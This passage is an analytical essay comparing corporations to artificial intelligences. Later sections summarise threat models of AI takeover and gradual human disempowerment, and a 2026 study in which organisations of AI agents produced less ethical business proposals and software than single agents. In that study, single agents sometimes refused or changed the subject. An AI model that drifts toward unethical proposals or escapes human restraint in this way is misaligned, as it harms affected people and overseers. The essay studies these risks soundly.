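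The estimated half-life depends on how one treats the companies that were still alive when the records ended. Leaving them out gives 7 years, which is too short because many of the longest lives are excluded. Three methods that include them give between 10.5 and 11.9 years.

Earlier researchers disagreed about when companies are most at risk. Some thought it was at the start, before they have customers and experience, and others thought it was a few years later, when the founding capital runs out. Still others expected old companies to die more often, because they accumulate rules and habits that make them slow to change. Daepp and colleagues found that slightly fewer companies die in their first few years than a constant rate would predict, and that age makes little difference after that. With a half-life of ten years, roughly 7% of companies of any age disappear in the following year. This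 fits poorly with the image of the firm as a body that grows, matures and declines.

"Death" covers very different events here. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8%. Another 15.2% of the companies came off the stock exchange, and some of these may have carried on under private owners. When the haulage company buys a rival, the rival stops reporting sales, but its lorries go out the next morning with mostly the same drivers. Unlike a colony of the sort Wheeler had in mind, the rival ends as a legal person while many of its routines continue, at least until the new owners change them.

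The figures also provide little evidence about very old firms, because small errors in the death rate make an enormous difference over centuries. Daepp and colleagues extrapolated a rate of about 0.1 a year, equivalent to a half-life of just under 7 years, and concluded that if the world had 100 million companies, 4,500 might survive for a century and none for two. With a half-life of ten years, nearly 98,000 would survive for a century and about 95 for two. The researchers also noted that their data suggest more very long-lived firms than a constant death rate allows.

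*On the Mortality of Companies*, published in 2022, measures companies' lifetimes from their founding instead of from their first reported sales. It covers 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange, when the index began in 1984 but were not in it in 2021. Their lifetimes ranged from 13 years, for an oil company, to 259, for a brewery. The sample is small and includes only companies that had already become very large, so it cannot give a typical lifespan. It shows that a company may have existed for a long time before it entered records like those Daepp and colleagues used.

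Coke was describing the corporation's legal status when he called it "immortal". In practice, most listed companies vanish within a few decades. Even the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, by tradition founded in 578 and often called the oldest company in the world, went into liquidation in 2006, when another corporation bought its assets. These short lifespans count against the argument that corporations will outlast and outmanoeuvre us because they never die.

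### Bankers tossing coins

A firm might still change how its members behave at work. Barnard had distinguished people's own motives from the purposes they adopt in their roles, and in 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal published an experiment that seemed to show people shifting from one to the other. According to the University of Zurich's summary, the researchers randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. They asked one group about their work, such as how long they had been in banking, and the other about their leisure.

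Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand which side would win about $20 on each toss, so anyone willing to lie could claim up to $200. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid out only if a person's reported winnings at least equalled those of a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial. They could not tell which individuals had lied, but honest reports should average close to 50% wins.

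Bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their coin tosses, close enough to 50% to be chance. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, this second group misreported about 16% of its losing tosses as wins. Being asked about work did not have the same effect on 133 employees of other industries.

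The researchers concluded that the business culture in parts of banking tends to tolerate or encourage dishonesty. They warned against concluding that bankers are generally dishonest, or that the whole industry has this culture, because the participants were not a random sample of the industry. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that the study's design leaves open the possibility that the bankers were behaving as their profession requires.

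*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 1,282 people in five new samples. The table gives the average number of wins people reported in ten tosses.

| Sample | People | Wins after questions about leisure | Wins after questions about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers in the original study | 128 | 5.16 | 5.82 |
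| Asia Pacific bankers | 620 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| Middle Eastern bankers | 148 | 5.49 | 5.69 |
| Asia Pacific non-bankers | 242 | 5.48 | 5.85 |
| Middle Eastern non-bankers | 67 | 5.11 | 5.03 |
| European non-bankers | 205 | 5.26 | 5.22 |

None of the differences in the new samples was statistically significant. The largest was among people who did not work in banks.

The new study differed from the old one in several ways. The maximum reward was $140, and the participants worked at commercial banks, whereas Rahwan and colleagues describe the original participants as investment bankers. It is also unclear whether the reminder worked in the Middle East. To check, the researchers gave people word puzzles that they could complete with a banking word or an ordinary one. Of the 71 people who had just answered questions about work, 47 completed one puzzle as "clock" and only two as "stock". Many completed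 another as "cooker", a local word for an oven, instead of "broker".

A more serious problem is that banks could choose whether to take part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks accepted. Banks whose managers suspected a problem with their culture had strong reason to refuse, especially after the publicity for the first experiment.

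FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "failed". That is fair as a summary but a little too strong. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread puts the effect of the reminder between 0 and 1.3 extra wins in the original study and between −0.2 and 0.4 among the Asia Pacific bankers, so the ranges overlap. The larger study makes a big effect unlikely in that bank, but it does not rule out a small one there or a bigger one in a bank that refused to take part.

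Even the original result would be odd evidence for a superorganism, because the bankers who lied took money from the researchers for themselves and their employer gained nothing. If their jobs had taught them to do this, the jobs had made them more selfish rather than more devoted to the bank. In a separate experiment, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal found that bank employees took significantly less risk with real money after being reminded of their profession. If a role does change people's conduct, it evidently does not always do so in the direction that critics of banks would expect.

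### Groups against groups

Evidence that groups behave differently from individuals is stronger. In 2003 the psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined 130 comparisons between individuals and groups playing games in which each side can gain by exploiting the other. In a typical game, the two sides face the same problem as the two loaders, except that the temptation is to compete rather than to slack.

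*Beyond the Group Mind* found that groups generally competed more than individuals did, and that the difference was larger when the conflict of interest was more severe. It attributed this to greed and fear. People in a group can support one another in putting their own side first, and they tend to expect another group to be less trustworthy than another person. The title suggests that this explanation was meant to replace the older idea of a group mind.

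Most of this research used small groups of students who had just met and were playing for small sums in a laboratory. Companies have lawyers, long relationships with suppliers and reputations to protect, which may make them more cooperative than these groups, but they also have sales targets, which may make them less so. The safest conclusion is that two negotiating teams may reach a worse result than two of their members would have reached alone, and that this can happen without a firm having a will of its own.

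### Computers and the size of firms

If a firm resembles an organism, its communications might be its nervous system, and better computers might let it grow larger. The computer designer Danny Hillis has suggested that computing holds large firms together. Under Coase's theory, however, computers could make firms larger or smaller, depending on which costs they reduce more. Cheaper coordination inside a firm favours larger firms, while making it cheaper to find suppliers, compare prices and check deliveries favours buying from others.

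In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues compared American industries and found that firms were later smaller, on average, in those that had invested more in information technology. The decline was greatest two to three years after the investment. For example, a manufacturer that could order parts electronically might have closed its own workshop and bought from specialists. But the data covered whole industries, so some other change in those industries could have caused both the investment and the decline.

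The economist James Bessen reached a very different result in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020). He estimated how much software an industry's firms wrote for their own use from the share of its workers in software jobs. Industries with more of this software became more concentrated, meaning their four largest firms took a larger share of sales, and Bessen attributed most of the rise in concentration to the software. His measure is indirect, and large firms may hire programmers because they are already large. He used a statistical method designed to separate cause from effect, but such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

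In 2023 Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang linked greater use of information technology to larger firms and higher concentration. Sales grew more than employment, so a firm could take over much more of its market without a matching increase in staff.

The older and newer findings can both be right, partly because they measure different things. Suppose an industry has ten firms, each selling £10 million a year. Later, one firm sells £60 million and sixteen small ones sell £2.5 million each. The average firm has shrunk from £10 million to about £5.9 million, while the share of the four largest has risen from 40% to 67.5%. Computers would produce this pattern if they made it easy to start a small firm and profitable to run a giant one.

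The technology had also changed since the 1980s, when much of what companies bought was available to their competitors too and helped companies deal with one another. Bessen was studying software that large firms wrote and kept to themselves. A retailer that spends £100 million on a stock system pays £1 million a shop if it has 100 shops and £100,000 if it has 1,000, so the system is worth far more to the larger chain. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found that leading American firms in services, retailing and wholesaling had grown largely by opening in more places, as one would expect if they were spreading such costs.

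Software also copies a routine more faithfully than a trained manager can, which makes Nelson and Winter's comparison with inheritance more convincing than it was in 1982. The best-supported part of the superorganism claim is that a firm's organisation can persist and spread while the people in it come and go. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a firm's members come to share a single interest, as clones do. When a chain opens its thousandth shop, it can install the same stock rules and credit limits as in the first, but the new manager still has her own career interests and may leave for a competitor within the year. The evidence also counts against the idea that large companies are practically immortal.

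## Corporations described as early artificial intelligences, and the replies

A chain that runs a thousand shops on the same stock rules looks a little like one large program, and some writers have called corporations artificial intelligences. They usually had in mind the fear that people may one day build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and lose control of it. If corporations are already powerful artificial agents, people have had centuries of experience with something similar, but the writers disagreed about what to learn from it.

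### Kuipers and the second species

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) used a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A company qualifies because it takes in sales reports and acts through contracts and payments. It also makes plans, and Kuipers thought most of its knowledge was in its members' heads, including how to get along in the company. He put governments, unions and churches in the same genus.

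Kuipers argued that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member, pointing out that Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He compared the struggle among the managers to competition among neurons that excite and inhibit one another until one dominates. The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but Apple may still have been nothing more than the managers and directors who wanted him out. A contract theorist would say simply that this group won the struggle.

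Kuipers thought corporations had a drive to survive because competition removes those without one, whereas a robot may or may not have such a drive. He also thought corporations could accumulate wealth for longer than any human being, but he may have overstated this advantage. Daepp and colleagues measured a ten-year half-life for listed companies. At that rate, only one in sixteen would last forty years, though when a company is bought, the buyer often keeps its capital together.

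Kuipers believed the risk of a robot takeover was very small and worried more about companies. In his darkest scenario, people survive as chickens and dairy cows do, in a world that others run for their own purposes. He did not think this was inevitable, and he wanted companies to behave as responsible members of society. He wrote that shame and guilt make people fulfill duties that the law leaves out. He held that a company can feel neither, so such pressure can work only on the people inside it.

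A forum post called *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI") suggested a way to tell whose goals a company serves. In its example, Joe works for Apple and wants more money for himself. If he controlled the company, it would give its money to him. Instead it tries to make money for Apple, as if it had copied his goal and replaced his name with its own. Readers replied that money for Apple is money for its shareholders, and that high executive pay looks very much like Joe controlling the company. The test still helps to distinguish a firm that insiders have captured from one like the haulage company, which keeps growing although its chief executive has had enough.

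### Old, slow AI

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk at a computing congress in Leipzig, the British science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) said that artificial intelligence had arrived between 1553 and 1844 in the form of "very old, very slow AIs" called corporations. He dismissed the singularity, the supposed moment when self-improving machines transform the world, as a religious story, and thought the history of companies was a better guide to what new software would do.

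Stross borrowed the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. He also borrowed instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals will need some of the same things along the way. Every company needs revenue, he argued, whether it brews beer or sells insurance, just as every mammal needs to breathe. When changing the law is an easier way to get revenue than pleasing customers, companies lobby. Regulators may come from the industry they regulate and keep its outlook, or they may be too slow. The European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files used for tracking, in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people.

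Stross's comparison of revenue to breathing weakens the claim that companies maximize revenue, because no mammal tries to breathe as much as possible. A company needs enough revenue to carry on, which makes revenue a constraint in Simon's sense. What it does beyond that depends on its bonuses, shareholders and rivals. Stross himself said that real companies have several aims at once, including those of whoever is in charge. He also called them "hive superorganisms", which they are not by biologists' standards. But his account of lobbying and slow regulators doesn't depend on companies being superorganisms or maximizing revenue.

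Ted Chiang, an American science fiction writer, published a similar comparison the same month to criticise the technology industry. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations already lack this kind of insight. The people in charge are capable of it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists who feared superintelligence had imagined "a devil in their own image". He was more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and wanted companies to show the restraint that the imaginary machine lacks.

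The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligences would both pursue a narrow goal and ignore most of what people value, but denied that this makes the fear of superintelligence absurd. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argued, but nobody thinks the existence of stars makes fusion power impossible. Alexander also distrusted Chiang's psychological explanation for the fear, since anyone can explain away a worry by finding a resemblance between the worrier and the thing he fears. He traced the worry not to Silicon Valley but to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time.

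Several readers of Slate Star Codex replied that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, and that his criticism of it stands whether or not AI is dangerous. They were right about most of the essay. But Chiang also denied that the technologists' fears, however sincere, were evidence of a real threat, and he needed an argument about machines to dismiss that threat. He suggested that a superintelligent machine ought to realise that endless strawberry fields are in nobody's interest. This assumes that an agent which understands an objection will act on it, which seems doubtful given his own account of corporations, whose managers can understand the harm and carry on.

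### Hillis on computers and the firm's goals

In a short essay, *I Think, Therefore AI*, Danny Hillis (2015) described governments and corporations as semi-autonomous constructions designed to serve people. In *Emergences*, a talk to a group of scientists and writers, Hillis (2019) placed these organisations and computers in a much longer history. In his account, simple things combine into a more complicated whole, which then develops a separate system for handling information. Self-sustaining chemical reactions acquired DNA, multicellular bodies acquired brains, and human societies acquired writing, law and eventually computers. Hillis suspected that another level of organisation was already forming, and thought people had trouble noticing it because they expected artificial intelligence to look like a robot.

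Before information technology, he argued, companies could not grow very large because they could not hold together. Later, companies filled skyscrapers with people whose whole job was to call others in the same company. Then machines began to take over decisions as well as messages. Employees used to be able to ignore a policy they thought was unkind or made no sense in a particular case, but once the policy is in the software, they can't help the customer even if they want to.

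Hillis thought that companies, as hybrids of people and machines, develop goals that differ from those of their founders, shareholders, employees and customers, and that none of these groups controls them. He said conspiracy groups flourished on Facebook because of its business model, although nobody at the company had decided that they should. He expected AI to become the brain of such hybrids rather than a separate creature.

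The argument about coded policy is convincing, and the credit limit that blocks the grocer's order is a small example. But a program that stops clerks from making exceptions also gives whoever writes the policies more control over the company than a Victorian manager had, at least until that person leaves and nobody reviews what they wrote.

The conspiracy groups are weak evidence for the same reason as the kettle company's idle December. Nobody chose them, but Hillis gave no reason to think the company would have acted to bring them back if they had disappeared. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who was in the audience, offered a better candidate for an emergent goal. He said that a small restaurant tries to make money and survive, while a huge chain can also try to shape the regulations it faces and its customers' tastes. If large companies do this regardless of who runs them, their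 size or organisation may be responsible, though their managers usually want it too.

Hillis argued that individuals cannot control such companies, citing Ashby's law, which he took to mean that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. Someone who wanted to decide everything Google does might need that many states, but Ashby counted only disturbances that change the outcome. A council can use a weighbridge and a barrier to protect a weak bridge from a haulage company's lorries without understanding the company's routes, contracts or bonus scheme.

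On Hillis's reading, the law would also protect people from companies, since a whole society has more possible states than any company in it. A lack of control over a company would not show that the company has goals, since nobody controls the weather, which has no goals.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had grown large without computers. Hillis answered that the company was less tightly coordinated and, unlike Google, could not set a policy and check that everyone followed it. Brooks later said that the company did have an information technology, since schools taught people to write and calculate in a uniform way so that one clerk could replace another anywhere in its operations. Prony's calculators and the London Prudential's clerks support Brooks. The findings on computing and firm size are mixed and only partly support Hillis.

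The psychologist Alison Gopnik asked why anyone should expect corporations' goals to conflict with ours, when people had become healthier and had fewer accidents since industrialisation. The physicist Seth Lloyd replied that life expectancy, nutrition and height had declined in England between 1730 and 1850 as people left the countryside for the factories. Both may be right, because Gopnik was thinking of a longer period. Rising welfare also proves less about corporations' goals than it seems to, since Kuipers's dairy cow may be healthier than a wild one even though the farmer keeps her for the milk.

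Gopnik also doubted that anything special was happening now. Josiah Wedgwood was already enforcing policies in his pottery works in the eighteenth century, and the telegraph had raised the speed of messages from a fast horse's to light's. Hillis conceded that he was not sure there was a tipping point, and said his "now" included railways and the telegraph.

Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine learning, gave a better answer. He said that a company may cause new trouble by doing what companies have always done, but more effectively. In machine learning, regularisation means holding a system back from fitting its target too closely. Griffiths suggested that some incompetence used to do this for companies. For example, an editor who has to guess which stories will sell newspapers prints some that don't, and a few of those may be important. With software that measures every click, the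 editor can drop the stories that don't sell, including any important ones.

Hillis was fairly optimistic about where this would lead. He thought a cell was generally better off as part of a body, even though it gives up a good deal to join, including its freedom to reproduce. He wanted people to work out how to build something like the laws of robotics into corporations, which ought to be easier, rather than worry about hypothetical machines. But he also said that corporations had become too powerful politically for people to tax them properly, which makes it hard to see how people could build laws into them.

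During the discussion, Gopnik mentioned that the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman had made the same argument about corporations and nation states. Runciman later developed it at book length in *The Handover* (2023). According to Publishers Weekly's review, he described modern states and corporations as machine-like "artificial persons" that outlive their human members and handle more information than any individual could. But Kirkus Reviews quotes him as calling them "both like and unlike AIs".

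Merion West's review of *The Handover* interprets the book as a plea for democratic states to discipline the people who control the new technology. On that reading, Runciman wanted the comparison to show that people will need one kind of artificial person to restrain another. This use of the comparison differs from Chiang's and makes the quality of governments at least as important as the behaviour of companies.

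### What a company cannot do

Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, set out his objections in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He distinguished work that many people can do in parallel from problems that one person has to solve alone. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had set out to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than its strongest player. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a crowd of people cooperating over the internet. Yudkowsky thought business strategy was more like Go than like designing airliners, which would explain why an outsider can often see a better plan than the one a company is following.

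Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show how much a company gains by asking more people for ideas. In the model, the quality of ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. The company asks each person for one idea and uses the best.

| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
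| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

The first hundred people raise the average by 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. Miles reported even smaller gains from his own simulation, and those gains would fit a standard deviation of about 10.

The model also overestimates the company, because colleagues tend to think of the same things and somebody in charge has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing Go against the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that an expert commentator took for a mistake but that turned out to be crucial to winning the game. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected it.

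A company cannot think faster than its people. Prony's calculators could fill in many columns at the same time, but hiring more of them would not have sped up any single column, because each number depended on the one before. Miles compared a company to a computer disk sent through the post, which carries a great deal of data but takes days to arrive. He thought this slowness was a big part of why governments can control companies. If he was right, Stross concedes much of the case against his own comparison by using the word "slow".

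Bostrom had already drawn some of these distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence would do what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary, explains that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A quality superintelligence would think better thoughts. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform every existing system in many very general fields.

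AISafety.info places companies closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity. Bostrom's definition also excludes present-day companies because it sets the threshold far above anything that exists now, so it cannot be used to judge how dangerous an existing company is.

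A commenter on the article points out that organising people differs from adding more of them, and that nobody knows how much clever organisation could achieve. Prony's project gives this some support, since people who could only add and subtract worked together to produce logarithms. But they depended on a few mathematicians, and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the hard thinking had still happened in individual minds.

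Yudkowsky also thought that companies put little effort into improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on matters such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results embarrass managers. Most of a company's thinking happens in human brains, which it cannot redesign. A commenter on *The UFAI among us* objected that a company using today's methods with 1950s technology would have outmanoeuvred its 1950s competitors. That is plausible, but those methods took decades to develop, and rivals could copy them along the way.

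Companies are also restrained by other large companies, governments and trading partners, whose people think as fast as their own. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might escape this restraint. If one AI project were two months ahead of the next, and its system began to think a hundred times as fast as a person, it could do nearly seventeen years' worth of thinking in those two months. This is the most speculative part of his reply, and he acknowledged that such a lead would depend on how much a system gains by investing in its own intelligence.

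His remaining objection was that a company's members will refuse some things. He granted that tobacco companies had behaved like psychopaths, but said they consist of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. Members also consider their own interests. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to others.

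Yudkowsky seems right about acts this extreme. A corporation's members are a weaker safeguard when the harm falls on strangers and each person does only a small part of it, as the forgeries at Wells Fargo showed. People who handle only one step of a process may never see a reason to refuse.

### Large models as markets and bureaucracies

Earlier writers had mostly treated companies as agents to make a point about AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued instead that large AI models are not agents, and that markets and bureaucracies are a better guide to them than any imaginary superintelligence.

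The price of wheat reflects much of what people want and what farming costs, but leaves out nearly all the detail. A large language model, which learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text, similarly condenses what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues thought that people turn large systems like these into characters because the systems are hard to think about, and they called chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

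They wanted to move the debate from machines taking over to who gains and who loses. A summary can leave out something vital, as when central banks watched a few key figures before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market. Societies dealt with earlier technologies of this kind by inventing institutions such as peer review, libel law and deposit insurance, which took sustained effort and needed continual revision.

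Farrell and Shalizi wrote in *AI as social technology* (2026) that the older systems, like current AI, lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality. On their account, the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

The technology writer Tom Slee had taken a position between these two camps in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023). He compared a corporation to an ant colony, which makes decisions although no ant is in charge. He argued that groups do not always act in their members' interests, so must be acting in their own. That does not follow, since the kettle company's idle December served nobody's interests, including its own. But Slee also warned that companies and AI systems do not have values or a point of view as people do, and that they seem to have them partly because they communicate in words.

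Grouping markets with bureaucracies is awkward for Farrell and colleagues' purpose, because a ministry, like a firm, has a plan and people who enforce it, while the wheat market has neither. Gopnik herself had said in the discussion with Hillis that superhuman organisations tend to have goals separate from those of individuals, though she may only have been granting him the point.

Farrell and colleagues' claim about AI has a similar gap. They may be right that a model does not become an agent just by getting larger, and a model that only predicts words may well have more in common with a library than with an agent. But developers also build such models into AI agents that check their results and try again. These agents pursue a target in the same minimal sense as the kettle planner's stock rule.

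### Which conclusions follow

Kuipers, Chiang and Hillis all thought that corporations deserved attention before superintelligence did. The case for regulating a company rests on the harm it does, and nobody needed a theory of AI to penalise Wells Fargo. Putting companies first is harder to justify because it requires some reason to think that dangerous AI is unlikely, far off or easy to deal with later, and a resemblance between companies and machines doesn't provide one.

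Yudkowsky called this use of the comparison "derailing". In the replies to *The UFAI among us*, he complained that it diverts effort from a neglected danger to a cause that already has millions of supporters. He also complained that people who call corporations superintelligences rarely say the same of governments or religions. The second complaint does not apply to Kuipers, Hillis or Runciman, who all included governments.

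The order may matter less than either side assumed, because the organisations most likely to build powerful AI are companies. One of Alexander's readers made this point in Chiang's defence. A law that stops a company from selling an unsafe system regulates both the company and the AI.

Others take comfort from the comparison, arguing that humanity has lived with superhuman corporations for centuries and has mostly prospered, so it can live with superhuman machines too. This does not follow if Yudkowsky and Miles are right about what has kept companies in check, because a machine need not be slow, surrounded by equals or made of people who can refuse. The history is also less reassuring than this argument suggests. Stross credited regulation with making cars much safer, but still counted about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

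Several problems from the history of corporations can happen again with AI: people reward a proxy measure, an industry captures its regulator, or a rule arrives years too late. The remedies may be harder to reuse, because an AI system contains nobody who fears fines, prison or disgrace, though these penalties can still influence the companies that build and run it.

The conclusion that AI could be a much worse problem than corporations follows only if someone builds a system with the properties Yudkowsky described, and comparing AI with corporations cannot establish whether anyone will. A system could also have some of those properties without the others. It might think very fast but be unable to improve itself, or have no reluctant members but face rivals as capable as itself.

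A company could also lose some of its present limits without superintelligence. If it handed most of its clerks' and managers' work to ordinary AI systems, it might react faster than its regulators, and it would have fewer people who could refuse an order.

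## Organisations staffed by AI systems, 2025 and 2026

Members who can refuse orders restrain a firm, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and so does the firm's need for their work. An employer has to offer terms that people will accept, and a government that depends on taxes from their wages has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that modern institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. If AI systems took over the work, that dependence would end, and people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

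### When institutions no longer need people

People also steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues thought that institutions' dependence on people's work and spending probably steers them more, and that we overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy's output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Suppose that in a small economy, workers receive £60 of every £100 and the owners of land, buildings and machines receive £40. If AI systems replace most of the workers and wages fall to £10, firms will soon focus more on what the owners want. The problem at this point is inequality, because the owners are still people. Kulveit and colleagues thought the problem could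 go further, with owners letting AI systems choose investments and suppliers until much of the economy served purposes that no person had chosen.

They expected owners to do this mainly because of competition. A firm that checks every decision may lose business to one that lets its systems act immediately. A firm can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a new employee takes years to train, and the employer must follow safety rules and pay a minimum wage and social security contributions. Young people who expect machines to take over a trade may stop learning it, which would make employers even more dependent on machines.

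Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compared a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, since oil revenue tends to make a government less answerable to its citizens. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would not face that risk. The oil comparison gives the argument some historical support but also suggests a limit. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may survive after a government loses the dependence on its citizens that helped to create them.

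Kulveit and colleagues warned that if governments made up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and giving everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their money, while the state would no longer depend on them for its taxes. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades to influence policy and public attitudes.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues described, people make a smaller share of economic decisions, but this may not look like a disaster because they grow richer and the economy grows strongly. In the worse one, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. The researchers admitted that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of human influence. They wanted to start by measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions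 that AI systems make.

The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all work, and cheap enough to use for that work. Until it is that cheap, comparative advantage should leave people some work, though perhaps at low pay.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that scenarios like this one show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thought they treat technology as an agent acting on people. He preferred the historian Alex Roland's image, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

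Jedlička noticed that Kulveit and colleagues considered only feedback that makes the problem worse, such as profits funding lobbying that leads to more profits. Feedback can also reduce a problem, as the kettle company's stock rule reduces a shortage. If layoffs lead to protests and then to restrictions on AI, the layoffs may slow down.

Jedlička also argued that people respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, office workers who expect to lose their jobs may organise against AI before it can do those jobs. He used the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. Such an upheaval may happen before the AI exists.

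Kulveit and colleagues had asked whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answered that strikes and protests lose their force once employers and governments can manage without the people taking part. This is a good answer for the later stages. Early on, when a company still needs most of its staff, a strike can hurt it as much as ever, so it matters a great deal whether people object at that stage. Jedlička's historical examples show that public reactions can redirect a technology, but not that they would do so in time. He also expected that major social conflict might accompany the spread of AI.

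### One agent against an organisation of agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 12 business tasks to test whether a group of AI agents behaves as well as a single agent. They defined an AI organisation as several agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers worked at the AI developer Anthropic, and their main results concern one of its models, Claude Opus 4.1.

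In ten of the tasks, the organisation was a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. Its agents acted as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another. The researchers based each task on a large penalty or settlement that an American federal agency had obtained from a real company. In one task, a regional bank wanted a bigger market share and higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aims through discriminatory lending and paid a large settlement. The bank did not ask for anything illegal, but an unscrupulous consultant could easily have suggested an illegal way to achieve its aims.

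In the other two tasks, the organisation was a software team. An agent acting as project manager divided up the work, and agents acting as programmers wrote the code and approved one another's contributions.

| Task | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy proposals | An AI grader applies criteria from business case competitions | An AI grader applies principles adapted from Claude's constitution |
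| A program that recommends news articles | Total views | Share of misinformation among the recommended articles |
| A program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis | Average cost per patient | Share of sepsis cases missed |

Claude's constitution is a published document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and Anthropic trains them to follow it. The ethics score therefore measures how closely the proposals follow Anthropic's principles. Shen and colleagues did not claim to measure whether the proposals are ethical in any wider sense.

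The researchers made the two goals in the software tasks conflict. They gave false news stories higher expected view counts than true ones. In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs eight times as much as sending him home, and a quarter of the patients have sepsis. If sending someone home costs £1, treating the 25 patients in 100 who have sepsis and sending the rest home costs £275, while sending everyone home costs £100 but misses every case.

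For comparison, a single agent running on the same model did each task. In the consultancy tasks, Shen and colleagues gave it the list of roles and asked it to imagine the discussion before writing its proposal. In the software tasks, they allowed it extra rounds of work because it had to do everything itself.

On average, the organisations got better business scores and worse ethics scores than the single agents. On the seven-point scale for proposals, the single agents' ethics scores were 2.92 points higher, nearly half the maximum possible difference of six points.

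Part of the gap came from refusals. Single agents sometimes declined to write the proposal or changed the subject, and organisations did so less often. These responses received full marks for ethics and very low marks for business. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points. In a task about increasing the use of a social media service, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 6.53 and organisations averaged 3.41. In a task about selling painkillers, the averages were 5.16 and 3.42.

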